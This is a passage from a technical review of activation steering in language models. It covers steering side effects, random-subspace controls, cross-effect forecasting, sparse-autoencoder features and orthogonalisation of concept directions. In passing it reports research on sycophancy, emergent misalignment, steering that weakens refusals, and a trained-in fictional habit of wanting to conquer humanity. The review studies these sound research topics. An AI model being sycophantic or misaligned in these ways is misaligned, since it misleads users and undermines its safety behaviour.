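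This comparison, again a reading of the published figures, has two possible explanations. The categories may share one plane, in which case pairwise overlap mostly measures noise around it. Or each category may have its own plane, but 60 requests are too few to locate it accurately, in which case better estimates could reveal a stronger link between overlap and side effects.

The larger models add to the uncertainty. The ordinary correlation between overlap and side effects was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. Sharma and colleagues report a "qualitatively different trend" in Mistral-Small-24B and conclude that the relationship depends on the architecture. Their appendix on these models also reports that larger angles to the decision subspace went with stronger side effects in several models, which contradicts the main text. A later passage in the same appendix agrees with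 the main text, placing the strongest effects at high overlap and small angles. One figure averages both principal angles of each plane, which may contribute to the discrepancy, because the second angle is often close to 90° and carries little information about coupling.

### Random subspaces and the amount removed

Sharma and colleagues also replaced each category plane with a random plane and repeated the ablation. The effects were 319 times smaller than the intended effects in Llama, 198 times smaller in Gemma and 147 times smaller in Mistral. The ratio varied widely by layer, from 11 to 366 in Mistral. They conclude that deleting two arbitrary dimensions would not produce the effects they measured.

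That conclusion is sound, but the ratios make the category planes look more special than they are. A random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average 2/4,096, or 0.05%, of an activation's squared length. A plane found by PCA on activation differences probably contains far more, since PCA selects high-variance directions. If a category plane contained 5%, projecting it out would remove about 100 times as much squared length, or 10 times as much length, as projecting out a random plane. If effects grow in proportion to the length removed, correcting for this difference would reduce a ratio of 319 to about 32. The paper does not report the share that its planes removed, so the actual correction cannot be calculated from the published data.

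The same objection applies to other studies whose random control subspace matches the removed subspace only in rank. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, removing a persona subspace from a misaligned model during generation reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank gave a rate of 28.2%.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured the imbalance and corrected for it. They found directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, in two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each direction is the difference between the average activation for one emotion and the average for the other seven. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The researchers then ablated this subspace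 while the model classified 600 tweets as positive or negative.

Ablating the emotion subspace removed 4.66% of the activations' squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one. Ablating random seven-dimensional subspaces removed only 0.77% and 0.35%. In the larger model, the emotion ablation therefore removed about 23 times as much as random ablations of equal rank.

To match the amounts, Khan and colleagues removed only a fraction β of the component in the emotion subspace. The squared length of the change is proportional to β². For each tweet, they measured the share of the activation's squared length that a random ablation removed, then searched for the β that made the emotion ablation remove the same share. The averages above imply a typical β of about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. They repeated the matching with 50 random subspaces per model, without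 using the sentiment labels.

| Loss of accuracy on tweets, in percentage points | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Emotion subspace, fully removed | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Emotion subspace, matched to the random one | 3.17 | 1.56 |

Matching reduced the ratio of the two losses from 12 to 4 in the smaller model and from 21 to 3.4 in the larger one. Most of the apparent advantage of the emotion subspace came from removing more of the activation. The remaining excess loss was 2.39 points in the smaller model (95% interval 1.21 to 3.67) and 1.10 points in the larger one (0.22 to 2.05).

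Both excesses remained statistically significant after a correction for the study's eight comparisons, though a stricter interval for the larger model included zero. On 600 sentences from film reviews, the excesses were only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction. Khan and colleagues treat all of these tests as exploratory.

Overlap is a plausible explanation for the excess on tweets. The emotion subspace contained 59% of the squared length of the smaller model's sentiment direction and 57% of the larger model's, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces. Removing the emotion subspace therefore removes much of the sentiment direction too. As Khan and colleagues point out, the experiment does not establish that emotion itself has a special role, because removing other subspaces that contain as much of the sentiment direction might do the same damage.

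Even a random direction of the right size can be too weak a control. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a vector against sycophancy and compared it with control directions, all scaled to change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector changed the score by 4.23. Directions drawn uniformly at random changed it by 1.12 on average, and the top 5% of them changed it by more than 2.35. When the random directions came from the eight leading principal components of the activations, the top 5% exceeded 3.84, or 91% of the real effect.

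None of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons includes a fair control. Category planes also come from PCA, so a fair control would use planes drawn from the directions in which activations vary most, and each would remove as much of the activation as the category plane it is compared with.

### A test with seven separate behaviours

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoided the common readout by testing seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate reward, each with its own set of questions. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along one behaviour's difference of means and measured the change in the average probability of answers that display another behaviour. Testing all 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in each model gave 1,176 measurements. Each push was 20% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

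The cosine similarity of two directions had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed side effect, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37 across the four models. When Raj compared the absolute cosine with the size of the side effect, the correlation was only 0.04. The cosine similarity therefore gave some indication of whether another behaviour would rise or fall, but almost none of how much it would change.

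Raj's test also handled the dependence between measurements more carefully than one that treats every pair as independent. It reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways, using the same reassignment for every model and depth, and recalculated the correlation each time. The reported p-value of 0.000198 equals 1/5,040, so no other labelling produced a correlation as strong as the real one. The correlation is weak, but it is very unlikely to be an accident of which behaviours were paired.

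The overlap score discards the sign, which was the useful part in Raj's experiment. That does not contradict the positive correlations in Sharma and colleagues' data, since Raj steered along single directions instead of ablating planes. But it gives little reason to expect those correlations to hold for less similar behaviours. Ong and colleagues point out in their study of 67 behaviours that keeping the sign would still leave the asymmetry unexplained.

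## One-way side effects and how far they can be forecast

When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness, the model also disclosed more uncertainty about its answers, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made its answers less thorough. The cosine similarity between the two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both results. They tested thousands of such combinations by steering three open-weight models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards 67 behaviours and measuring how each edit changed the other behaviours.

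### Building the cross-effect matrix

The behaviours cover seven uses of an assistant, including coding, tutoring, customer support and safety-sensitive requests. They include elements of style, such as using analogies or humour, and working habits, such as asking clarifying questions or checking an answer. Ong and colleagues computed a difference of means for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one layer near the middle of the model.

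A change in behaviour is visible only on prompts where the behaviour can appear. If steering made a model more empathetic, for instance, its answer to a question about sorting numbers would not show it. The researchers therefore wrote six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, faulty code, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline requests. For each of the 96 prompts, they sampled four answers at each of five steering strengths, from negative to positive. With 67 behaviours, that makes about 128,000 texts per model.

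The range of strengths for each behaviour was the widest over which the text stayed coherent. The largest usable strength was between 0.8% and 6% of the length of a typical activation in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 30% and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. Effect sizes are therefore comparable only within a model.

Another model, Gemma-4-31B, judged every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt p, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score for behaviour j as the strength of steering towards behaviour i increased. If βᵢⱼₚ is the slope of that line, the entry in row i and column j of the cross-effect matrix is the average slope over the P = 96 prompts:

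Mᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σₚ βᵢⱼₚ

Multiplying Mᵢⱼ by the width of the range of strengths for behaviour i gives the total change in score. For example, if the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the average slope is 5, the score changes by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points.

To separate real effects from noise, they computed

tᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / (sᵢⱼ/√P)

where sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. An entry counts as significant if tᵢⱼ is far enough from zero, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant entries below 5%. A behaviour counts as a source only if steering towards it reliably raised its own score, which was true of 52 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The rest served only as targets.

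The measurements are fairly repeatable. Matrices from two halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge from a different model family gave very similar rankings on the answers it rescored. The evidence that people would agree with the judge is weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 prominent behaviours, and agreement reached the team's preset level for only four of the behaviours.

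### Elaborate or terse

Between 33% and 50% of the tested entries were significant, so steering towards one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The experiment could not detect effects much smaller than 0.1, so the true share of affected pairs may be higher. In Gemma-3-4B, the largest side effect came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative (volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points. Steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

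Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This rules out the possibility that any push would produce such effects, but the control covered only six cases. Uniformly random directions are also a weak baseline, as Luo and colleagues found when they drew random directions from the leading principal components instead.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It is a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Edits that make answers more elaborate raise initiative, the use of examples and step-by-step teaching, and they lower punchiness and the tendency to give minimal answers. Other edits do the reverse. In symbols, the pattern is

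Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ is how much steering towards behaviour i makes answers more elaborate, and bⱼ is how much the score for behaviour j rises when answers become more elaborate.

Two checks suggest that the measured side effects are not mainly due to the judge giving longer answers higher scores on many behaviours. In unsteered answers, the strongest shared pattern in the scores explained only 9% to 10% of their variance. When Ong and colleagues removed the usual relation between length and score and rebuilt the matrix, the leading pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance.

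The pattern accounts for a larger share of the large effects than of the typical one. In 43% to 50% of the significant entries, it accounts for less than half of the effect. An editor who knows only that an edit makes answers longer will therefore foresee many of its biggest side effects but miss much of the detail.

### What a symmetric score cannot predict

Ong and colleagues also examined pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of these pairs, depending on the model (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen). Thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure are one example. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers split the prompts into random halves, both signs reappeared in both halves at least 95% of the time.

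Cosine similarity is symmetric, so any forecast computed from it is the same for Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ. When these have opposite signs, one forecast is wrong. The same is true of whitened cosines, the overlap score and every other symmetric measure. A mismatch between writing and reading directions, or mixing in later layers, can easily produce opposite signs.

The trade-off between elaborate and terse answers cannot produce them by itself. If the matrix contained nothing else, then

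MᵢⱼMⱼᵢ = (aᵢbⱼ)(aⱼbᵢ) = (aᵢbᵢ)(aⱼbⱼ) = MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ

Steering towards a source behaviour raises that behaviour's score, so Mᵢᵢ and Mⱼⱼ are both positive. The product MᵢⱼMⱼᵢ is then positive too, so the two effects have the same sign. Opposite signs must therefore come from the remaining third or so of the variance.

Ong and colleagues say that asymmetry "fundamentally limits" forecasts based on similarity, but such forecasts could still get 87% to 91% of the signs right on these pairs. A symmetric score gets one of the two signs right in every opposite-sign pair and could get both right in all the others. In their appendix, they also split the matrix into a part that is the same in both directions and a part that reverses. The symmetric part accounts for 59% to 65% of the total squared size, although this includes the effect of each edit on its own behaviour, which is symmetric by definition. Cosine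 similarity would still be useful for forecasting side effects if it predicted the symmetric part well.

### How much cosine similarity explains

To test cosine similarity as a predictor, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, used the remaining pairs to fit a straight line relating cosine to effect, and predicted the missing row and column from that line. They repeated this with several variants, including whitened cosines and cosines computed after removing the component that the directions share most strongly. The table shows the share of variance in the held-out entries that each measure explained.

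| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Raw cosine, shared component removed | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| Whitened cosine, best setting | 21% | 23% | 17% |
| Whitened cosine, shared component removed | under 1% | 3% | 3% |

Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19%, and the best variant explained 23%. These values are far below the symmetric share, so asymmetry is only part of the reason for the poor forecasts. Cosine similarity also misses most of what the two directions of influence have in common.

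No variant was best in all three models. Removing the shared component greatly improved raw cosine's forecasts in Gemma-3-12B but made them nearly useless in Qwen. Whitening is the safest choice in the table, but its advantage depends almost entirely on the shared component. Knowing which variant to use for a given model requires measuring the side effects, which makes the forecast unnecessary.

Ong and colleagues computed overlap scores between subspaces of up to eight dimensions per behaviour, but the extra dimensions generally left the prediction unchanged or weakened it. They do not treat this as a full test of the overlap score, because they steered along single directions. In a smaller experiment with 26 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, each steered at its own layer, cosine similarity explained none of the side effects. That experiment also used fewer prompts and different steering strengths,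 so the choice of layers may not be the only reason.

In the three models, a low cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged. For cosine similarity to work as a safety check, directions with a higher cosine should raise the refusal score more. The correlations between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. With about 50 directions per model, these values are compatible with zero, but their 95% intervals rule out any positive correlation above 0.19.

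Researchers disagree about whether overlap with a refusal direction explains the changes in safety that steering can cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, attribute the changes to this overlap and found a strong relation in five of six models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found cosines near zero and rejected simple overlap as the explanation. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, argue that overlap matters but that the standard refusal direction may not be the one most responsible.

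### Carrying the push to a later layer

Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that represents the source by the direction in which an editor writes and the target by a readout. It needs no steered text:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from the model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score each answer on all 67 behaviours.
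2. For each target behaviour j, fit a readout rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W, called the propagation map, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Forecast the effect of source i on target j as rⱼ·Wvᵢ.

Both fits use ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. The product Wvᵢ estimates the push's effect at the later layer, and its inner product with rⱼ estimates the change in the target's reading. The method requires only a readout for the target, so it also covers behaviours that steering cannot reliably produce.

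A two-dimensional example shows how the forecast can have opposite signs. Let v_A = r_A = (1, 0) and v_B = r_B = (0, 1), and let

W = [[1, −0.3], [0.4, 1]]

Then Wv_A = (1, 0.4), so steering towards A should raise B by 0.4 per unit of steering. But Wv_B = (−0.3, 1), so steering towards B should lower A by 0.3 per unit. The cosine between v_A and v_B is zero, which predicts no effect in either case.

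The forecast has the same form as w·Jv, the approximation that uses the Jacobian J of the later layers, but with W in place of J. J describes how those layers respond to a small change, while W summarises which later activations tend to follow which earlier ones in ordinary text. W can therefore include associations that the intervening layers do not create. W predicted 88% and 92% of the variance in later activations in the two Gemma models, but only 52% in Qwen. In all three models, side-effect forecasts improved when W was fitted with a heavier penalty than the one that best reproduced the later activations.

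### How well the forecaster ranks side effects

The researchers tested the forecaster on behaviours whose side effects it had never used. In one test, they withheld a source and measured how well the forecaster ranked its effects on the targets. In the other, they withheld a target and measured how well the forecaster ranked the effects of the sources on it. Both tests used only the 37 to 46 targets per model whose readouts reliably detected the behaviour in ordinary text. The table gives average rank correlations between forecast and measured effects.

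| | Gemma-3-4B: new source | Gemma-3-4B: new target | Gemma-3-12B: new source | Gemma-3-12B: new target | Qwen2.5-7B: new source | Qwen2.5-7B: new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Direct probe, rⱼ·vᵢ | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Propagation, rⱼ·Wvᵢ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
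| Reliability ceiling | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The direct probe uses the same readouts but leaves out the propagation map W, so comparing it with the full forecaster shows what W adds. The reliability ceiling is the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measured matrix.

The forecaster beat raw cosine in all six tests, by a statistically significant margin in five. It beat whitened cosine by a significant margin in four tests and roughly tied with it in the other two. Adding W improved the forecasts by 0.05 to 0.13 in every test. The correlations are still less than half the ceiling.

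The propagation map's advantage is less secure than it appears in the table. Ong and colleagues first used one fixed penalty for W, and the direct probe did better in both Gemma-3-12B tests. They then chose the penalty separately for each test, without using the withheld behaviour. This procedure is fair in itself, but they adopted it after seeing the earlier result. When they scored all 67 targets instead of only the reliable ones, the direct probe again did better in Gemma-3-12B, with 0.32 against 0.30 for new sources.

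Most of the remaining error comes from the readouts. The researchers steered the model, recorded how the later activation changed, and applied the readouts to that change. This removed any error from W, but the correlations for new sources rose only in Gemma-3-12B, to 0.45, and fell slightly in the other two models. When the researchers instead fitted new readouts to the measured side effects of all but one source, the correlations for the withheld source reached 0.65 to 0.70.

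The later activation therefore contains much more information about side effects than readouts fitted to ordinary text can extract. This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best for changing it. But an editor can fit the better readouts only by running many steering experiments on the same model.

### Sign and size

Someone editing a model wants to know whether a behaviour will go up or down and by how much. Ong and colleagues checked how often the forecaster predicted the correct sign for the tenth of entries with the largest predicted effects. It was right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

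The forecasts of direction were substantially more accurate than a constant guess but not than raw cosine similarity, although the paper's abstract says they substantially beat simple baselines. Raw cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right on the tenth of entries it ranked highest. In a matched comparison, the forecaster led by one to four percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The forecaster has a clearer advantage in coverage, because cosine similarity needs a working steering direction for the target, and 19% to 28% of the entries the forecaster selected lacked one.

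In Raj's test with seven behaviours, the cosine also partly predicted the sign of a side effect but barely predicted its size. Both results make raw cosine more useful than its share of explained variance suggests, at least for pairs with a large cosine. This holds despite the opposite-sign pairs, because most pairs that affect each other do so with the same sign.

The size of a side effect depends mainly on the target, which is the behaviour the judge scores. The target alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the source alone explains 5% to 15%. Some behaviours, such as initiative and the use of examples, respond to almost any edit. Sharma and colleagues found the reverse in two of their three smaller models, where the choice of plane to ablate explained nearly all the variance. Much of this difference comes from the study designs, because their refusal categories shared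 one readout, while each of the 67 behaviours has its own.

This suggests that, after an edit, one could simply check the behaviours that usually respond most. Ong and colleagues compared a simple list of these behaviours with the forecaster's list, using five targets per source. On the simple list, 42% to 54% of targets had side effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25% to 34% on the forecaster's list and about 10% by chance. However, making the simple list requires earlier measurements of how the same model responds to other edits.

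Geometry is more informative about the total amount of disturbance. The length of Wvᵢ, which estimates the size of the push that remains at the later layer, had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the average size of a source's side effects. For an aggregate of the raw direction geometry, the correlations were 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers used weaker pushes for directions that quickly damaged the text. Adjusting for strength lowered the correlations for the length of Wvᵢ to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero. But the adjustment may also remove part of the real effect, since quickly damaging the text is itself a sign that a direction is disruptive.

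*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that one easily computed property, the separation between the positive and negative examples used to build a steering vector, did not predict the strength of the vector's intended effect. The correlation was −0.045 across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from formatting habits to imitations of public figures.

### Side effects of sparse-autoencoder features

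In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) also tried to predict the total disturbance from an edit, but for sparse autoencoder features. Each feature has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it.

Duan tested 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder vector at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recorded two outcomes, collateral and stability. Collateral is the number of features at a later layer, out of a fixed set of frequently active ones, whose activation changed by more than 0.05. Stability is how consistently the edit shifted the model's next-token scores in the same direction across passages.

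The predictors are properties of the feature that can be computed before any steering, and they fall into four groups:

- **Geometry** covers the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the cosine between them, and crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- **Activation** covers how often and how strongly the feature is active in ordinary text.
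- **Co-activation** covers which other features tend to be active with it.
- **Direct output footprint** covers how the decoder vector would change the next-token scores if it reached the output without passing through any later layers.

Duan fitted a ridge regression to four fifths of the features and used it to predict the outcomes for the rest, repeating this with different splits until every feature had been held out. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured outcomes.

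| | GPT-2-small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral, geometry only | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.329 | 0.540 |
| Collateral, all predictors except activation strength | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |
| Stability, geometry only | 0.517 | 0.389 | 0.293 | 0.368 |
| Stability, all predictors except activation strength | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.396 | 0.447 |

Geometry helped predict collateral in most cases, but unevenly. In GPT-2-small, crowding was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.466. This fits the geometric argument that pushing along a direction with close neighbours should also move those neighbours. In Pythia-70M, geometry was almost no help, while the direct output footprint alone had a correlation of 0.588.

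The figure of 0.540 for Llama may partly reflect how hard each feature was pushed rather than its overlap with other features. Duan added each decoder vector at its original length. In the other three models all the decoder vectors have the same length, but in Llama the lengths vary by about 26% around their mean, so some features were pushed harder than others. Length had a correlation of 0.727 with the size of the edit's effect.

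Duan's second test largely avoids this problem. Duan used predictions to pick groups of clean and messy features that had been left out of the regression, steered with them on new passages, and divided the collateral by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean caused 26% less collateral per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy when Duan used all predictors except activation strength. With geometry alone, the reduction was 17%, but it was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In GPT-2-small, geometry alone gave a reduction of 13%, which was significant after one such correction but not after a stricter one. The reductions in Gemma and Pythia were only about 4%, and the one in Pythia was not significant.

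The usefulness of the predictors also depends on the dictionary. When Duan replaced Llama's dictionary of about 32,000 features with one of about 128,000 for the same model and layers, the predictors still outperformed simple baselines such as how often a feature is active. But picking features by their predicted cleanliness no longer reliably reduced collateral, and the remaining benefit was in stability.

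## Why making directions orthogonal does not make them independent

Orthogonalising concept directions before steering has reduced side effects only modestly in experiments. The method replaces a set of directions with new ones whose pairwise cosine similarities are zero, which removes the overlap that may cause side effects. It takes little compute and requires no measurements of behaviour. A two-dimensional example shows part of the reason why the reduction is modest.

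### Three ways to remove overlap

Take the directions v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6 and are 53.1° apart.

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation keeps one direction and subtracts from the next its component along the one already kept. Starting with v_A gives

v_B − (v_A·v_B)v_A = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Behaviour B's direction has turned by 36.9° and A's has not moved. Starting with v_B instead leaves v_B alone and turns v_A by 36.9°, to (0.8, −0.6). The editor therefore has to decide which behaviour keeps its direction.

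Löwdin orthogonalisation treats all the directions alike. *Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) calls it "democratic" and traces it to quantum chemistry, where it served to orthogonalise electron orbitals. Let the columns of S be the original directions, and let G = SᵀS be the table of their inner products. The new directions are the columns of

E = S G^(−1/2)

The order of the columns makes no difference, and E spans the same subspace as S (*LOCU*, 2026). Two unit vectors at an angle θ both turn by the same angle β, where θ + 2β = 90° (*Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, 2025). Here β is 18.4°, and the new directions are about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). According to *Coherence, superposition, and Löwdin symmetric orthogonalization* (2022), no other orthonormal set is closer to the originals. The total squared distance is 0.21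 in this example, compared with 0.40 for Gram–Schmidt.

Partial projection subtracts only a fraction of the shared component. Subtracting half of that component from v_B gives (0.3, 0.8), which is 16.3° from v_B and has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with v_A.

Suppose the model reads each behaviour along its original direction. The side effect of a push then depends on the push's inner product with the other behaviour's *original* direction, not its new one. The last two columns of the table give the side effect of a push of length 1.

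| Method | A turns by | B turns by | Cosine of new pair | Pushing A changes B by | Pushing B changes A by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0° | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gram–Schmidt, A first | 0° | 36.9° | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Löwdin | 18.4° | 18.4° | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Partial projection of B | 0° | 16.3° | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Each projected off the other | 36.9° | 36.9° | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Gram–Schmidt removes one of the two side effects, and Löwdin roughly halves both. Removing both requires subtracting from each direction its component along the other original direction. The resulting pair has a cosine of −0.6, so it is not orthogonal even in this simple model.

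### Modest gains when steering two behaviours

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue for orthogonalisation in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat less sycophantic without making it colder. The unsteered model scored 85.0% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered sycophancy to 46.0%, but it also lowered warmth to 26.5%. Adding the usual warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0%, while their two orthogonalised methods raised it to 42.0% and 43.0%. Sycophancy was 51.5% in all three cases. The gain in warmth is useful, but warmth was still well below its starting point.

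Their method rewrites an activation in coordinates that have one axis per steering vector, changes those coordinates, and converts the result back. By their formulas, changing one coordinate adds a multiple of the original steering vector, so the joint edit is still a weighted sum of the two original vectors, and the gain must come from different weights. Löwdin orthogonalization keeps the same span, so edits along its directions are also weighted sums of the original vectors. In the example above, pushing one unit down along A's new direction and one unit up along B's adds −1.58v_A + 1.58v_B, which an editor could also do with the original vectors by using a strength of 1.58 instead of 1.

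*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) examined a harder pair of behaviours: giving in to a user's unsupported pressure, and changing an answer when the user supplies evidence. Their directions had a cosine of around 0.6. The researchers removed from each direction its component along the original version of the other. Across four models, this raised the number of settings that improved the response to evidence without making the model give in to pressure more often from 5 to 10 out of 36, but in one model the number fell from two to one.

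### The Big Five after orthogonalisation

Bhandari and colleagues found that steering Llama-3-8B towards Openness changed Neuroticism more than Openness. They also tested whether making the trait directions orthogonal would help. They compared the original directions with five altered sets, produced by full Löwdin, regularised Löwdin, Gram–Schmidt, projection applied only to pairs with a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5, and removal of half the shared component from such pairs. They kept everything else about the steering the same.

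Full Löwdin orthogonalisation changed the gap in Openness between the two steered versions from 3.1 points to 2.9, and the gap in Neuroticism from −3.5 to −3.0. The side effect was still as large as the intended one. The next table averages the absolute effects over all five traits.

| Directions | Llama-3-8B: intended effect | Llama-3-8B: largest side effect | Ministral-8B: intended effect | Ministral-8B: largest side effect |
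|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Half of large overlaps removed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Full Löwdin | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The text also became less fluent. For Openness on Llama, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. Extraversion had the largest decline, from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the shared components help the model write fluently. But the baseline scores come from their earlier paper, so other differences between the two studies may explain some of the decline.

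With Gram–Schmidt, steering Llama towards Conscientiousness lowered that trait by 3.0 points, and steering it towards Extraversion lowered that trait by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues used QR decomposition, a standard matrix routine that can return a direction with its sign flipped. This is a likelier cause than their explanation, the order of the projections. Gram–Schmidt itself cannot reverse a direction, because whatever remains after subtracting a projection has a positive inner product with the original.

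This experiment is small. Nearly all the published averages are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, so each probably averages eight to ten answers. A single model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers. The regularised and full versions of Löwdin both brought every cosine below 10⁻⁸ and seem to have produced nearly the same directions, yet their scores differ by up to 0.3 points. With this much noise, a fall from 3.5 to 3.0 is hard to interpret. The evidence that large side effects persist is much clearer, since they appear in both tested models and for most traits.

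Bhandari and colleagues conclude that side effects persist "even when linear overlap is explicitly removed", but Löwdin orthogonalization does not remove all of it. They report that the new directions retained 0.83 to 0.94 of the original signal. If those figures are cosines between each original direction and its new version, then 12% to 31% of each original direction's squared length lies along the new directions for the other four traits. Some of the remaining side effects could therefore come from ordinary overlap.

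### Side effects without overlap

A cleaner test projects the other behaviour's original direction out of the steering vector. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, did this in a model where they had linked two behaviours themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits, such as loving owls and loving acacia trees. The trained model showed neither habit by default. They then steered it towards one habit and checked for the other, trying all 32 layers and a range of strengths. The table gives the highest rate at which the other habit appeared.

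| Steered habit | Other habit | Original vector | Other habit's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving owls | Loving acacias | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum physics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the overlap made almost no difference to the maximum. Each setting had only ten answers, and taking the highest result from many settings exaggerates the typical effect. But in a model that had not been given the documents, the original vectors never produced the other habit at any setting. A plausible explanation is that pushing the model towards one habit leads later layers to represent the character, who has both habits.

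Two directions can also be made orthogonal without changing what either edit does. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment and added random vectors orthogonal to them. The result changed by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average, which the study counts as negligible, so many different vectors steer about equally well. If the example above had a third axis that no later layer reads, we could add 0.77 along it to v_A and −0.77 to v_B. The new vectors, (1, 0, 0.77) and (0.6, 0.8, −0.77), would be orthogonal up to rounding, but each edit would have exactly the same effects as before.

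### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, propose a criterion that depends on what the model does with an edit. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other equally present in the activations at every layer. In symbols, for each layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x̃⁽ˡ⁾, λ)

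where x⁽ˡ⁾ is the normal activation and x̃⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation when μ has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. The same must hold with λ and μ exchanged.

Orthogonality depends only on the two vectors, so it can be checked without running the model. Representational independence also depends on the prompts and on the later layers, which can mix directions that start out orthogonal.

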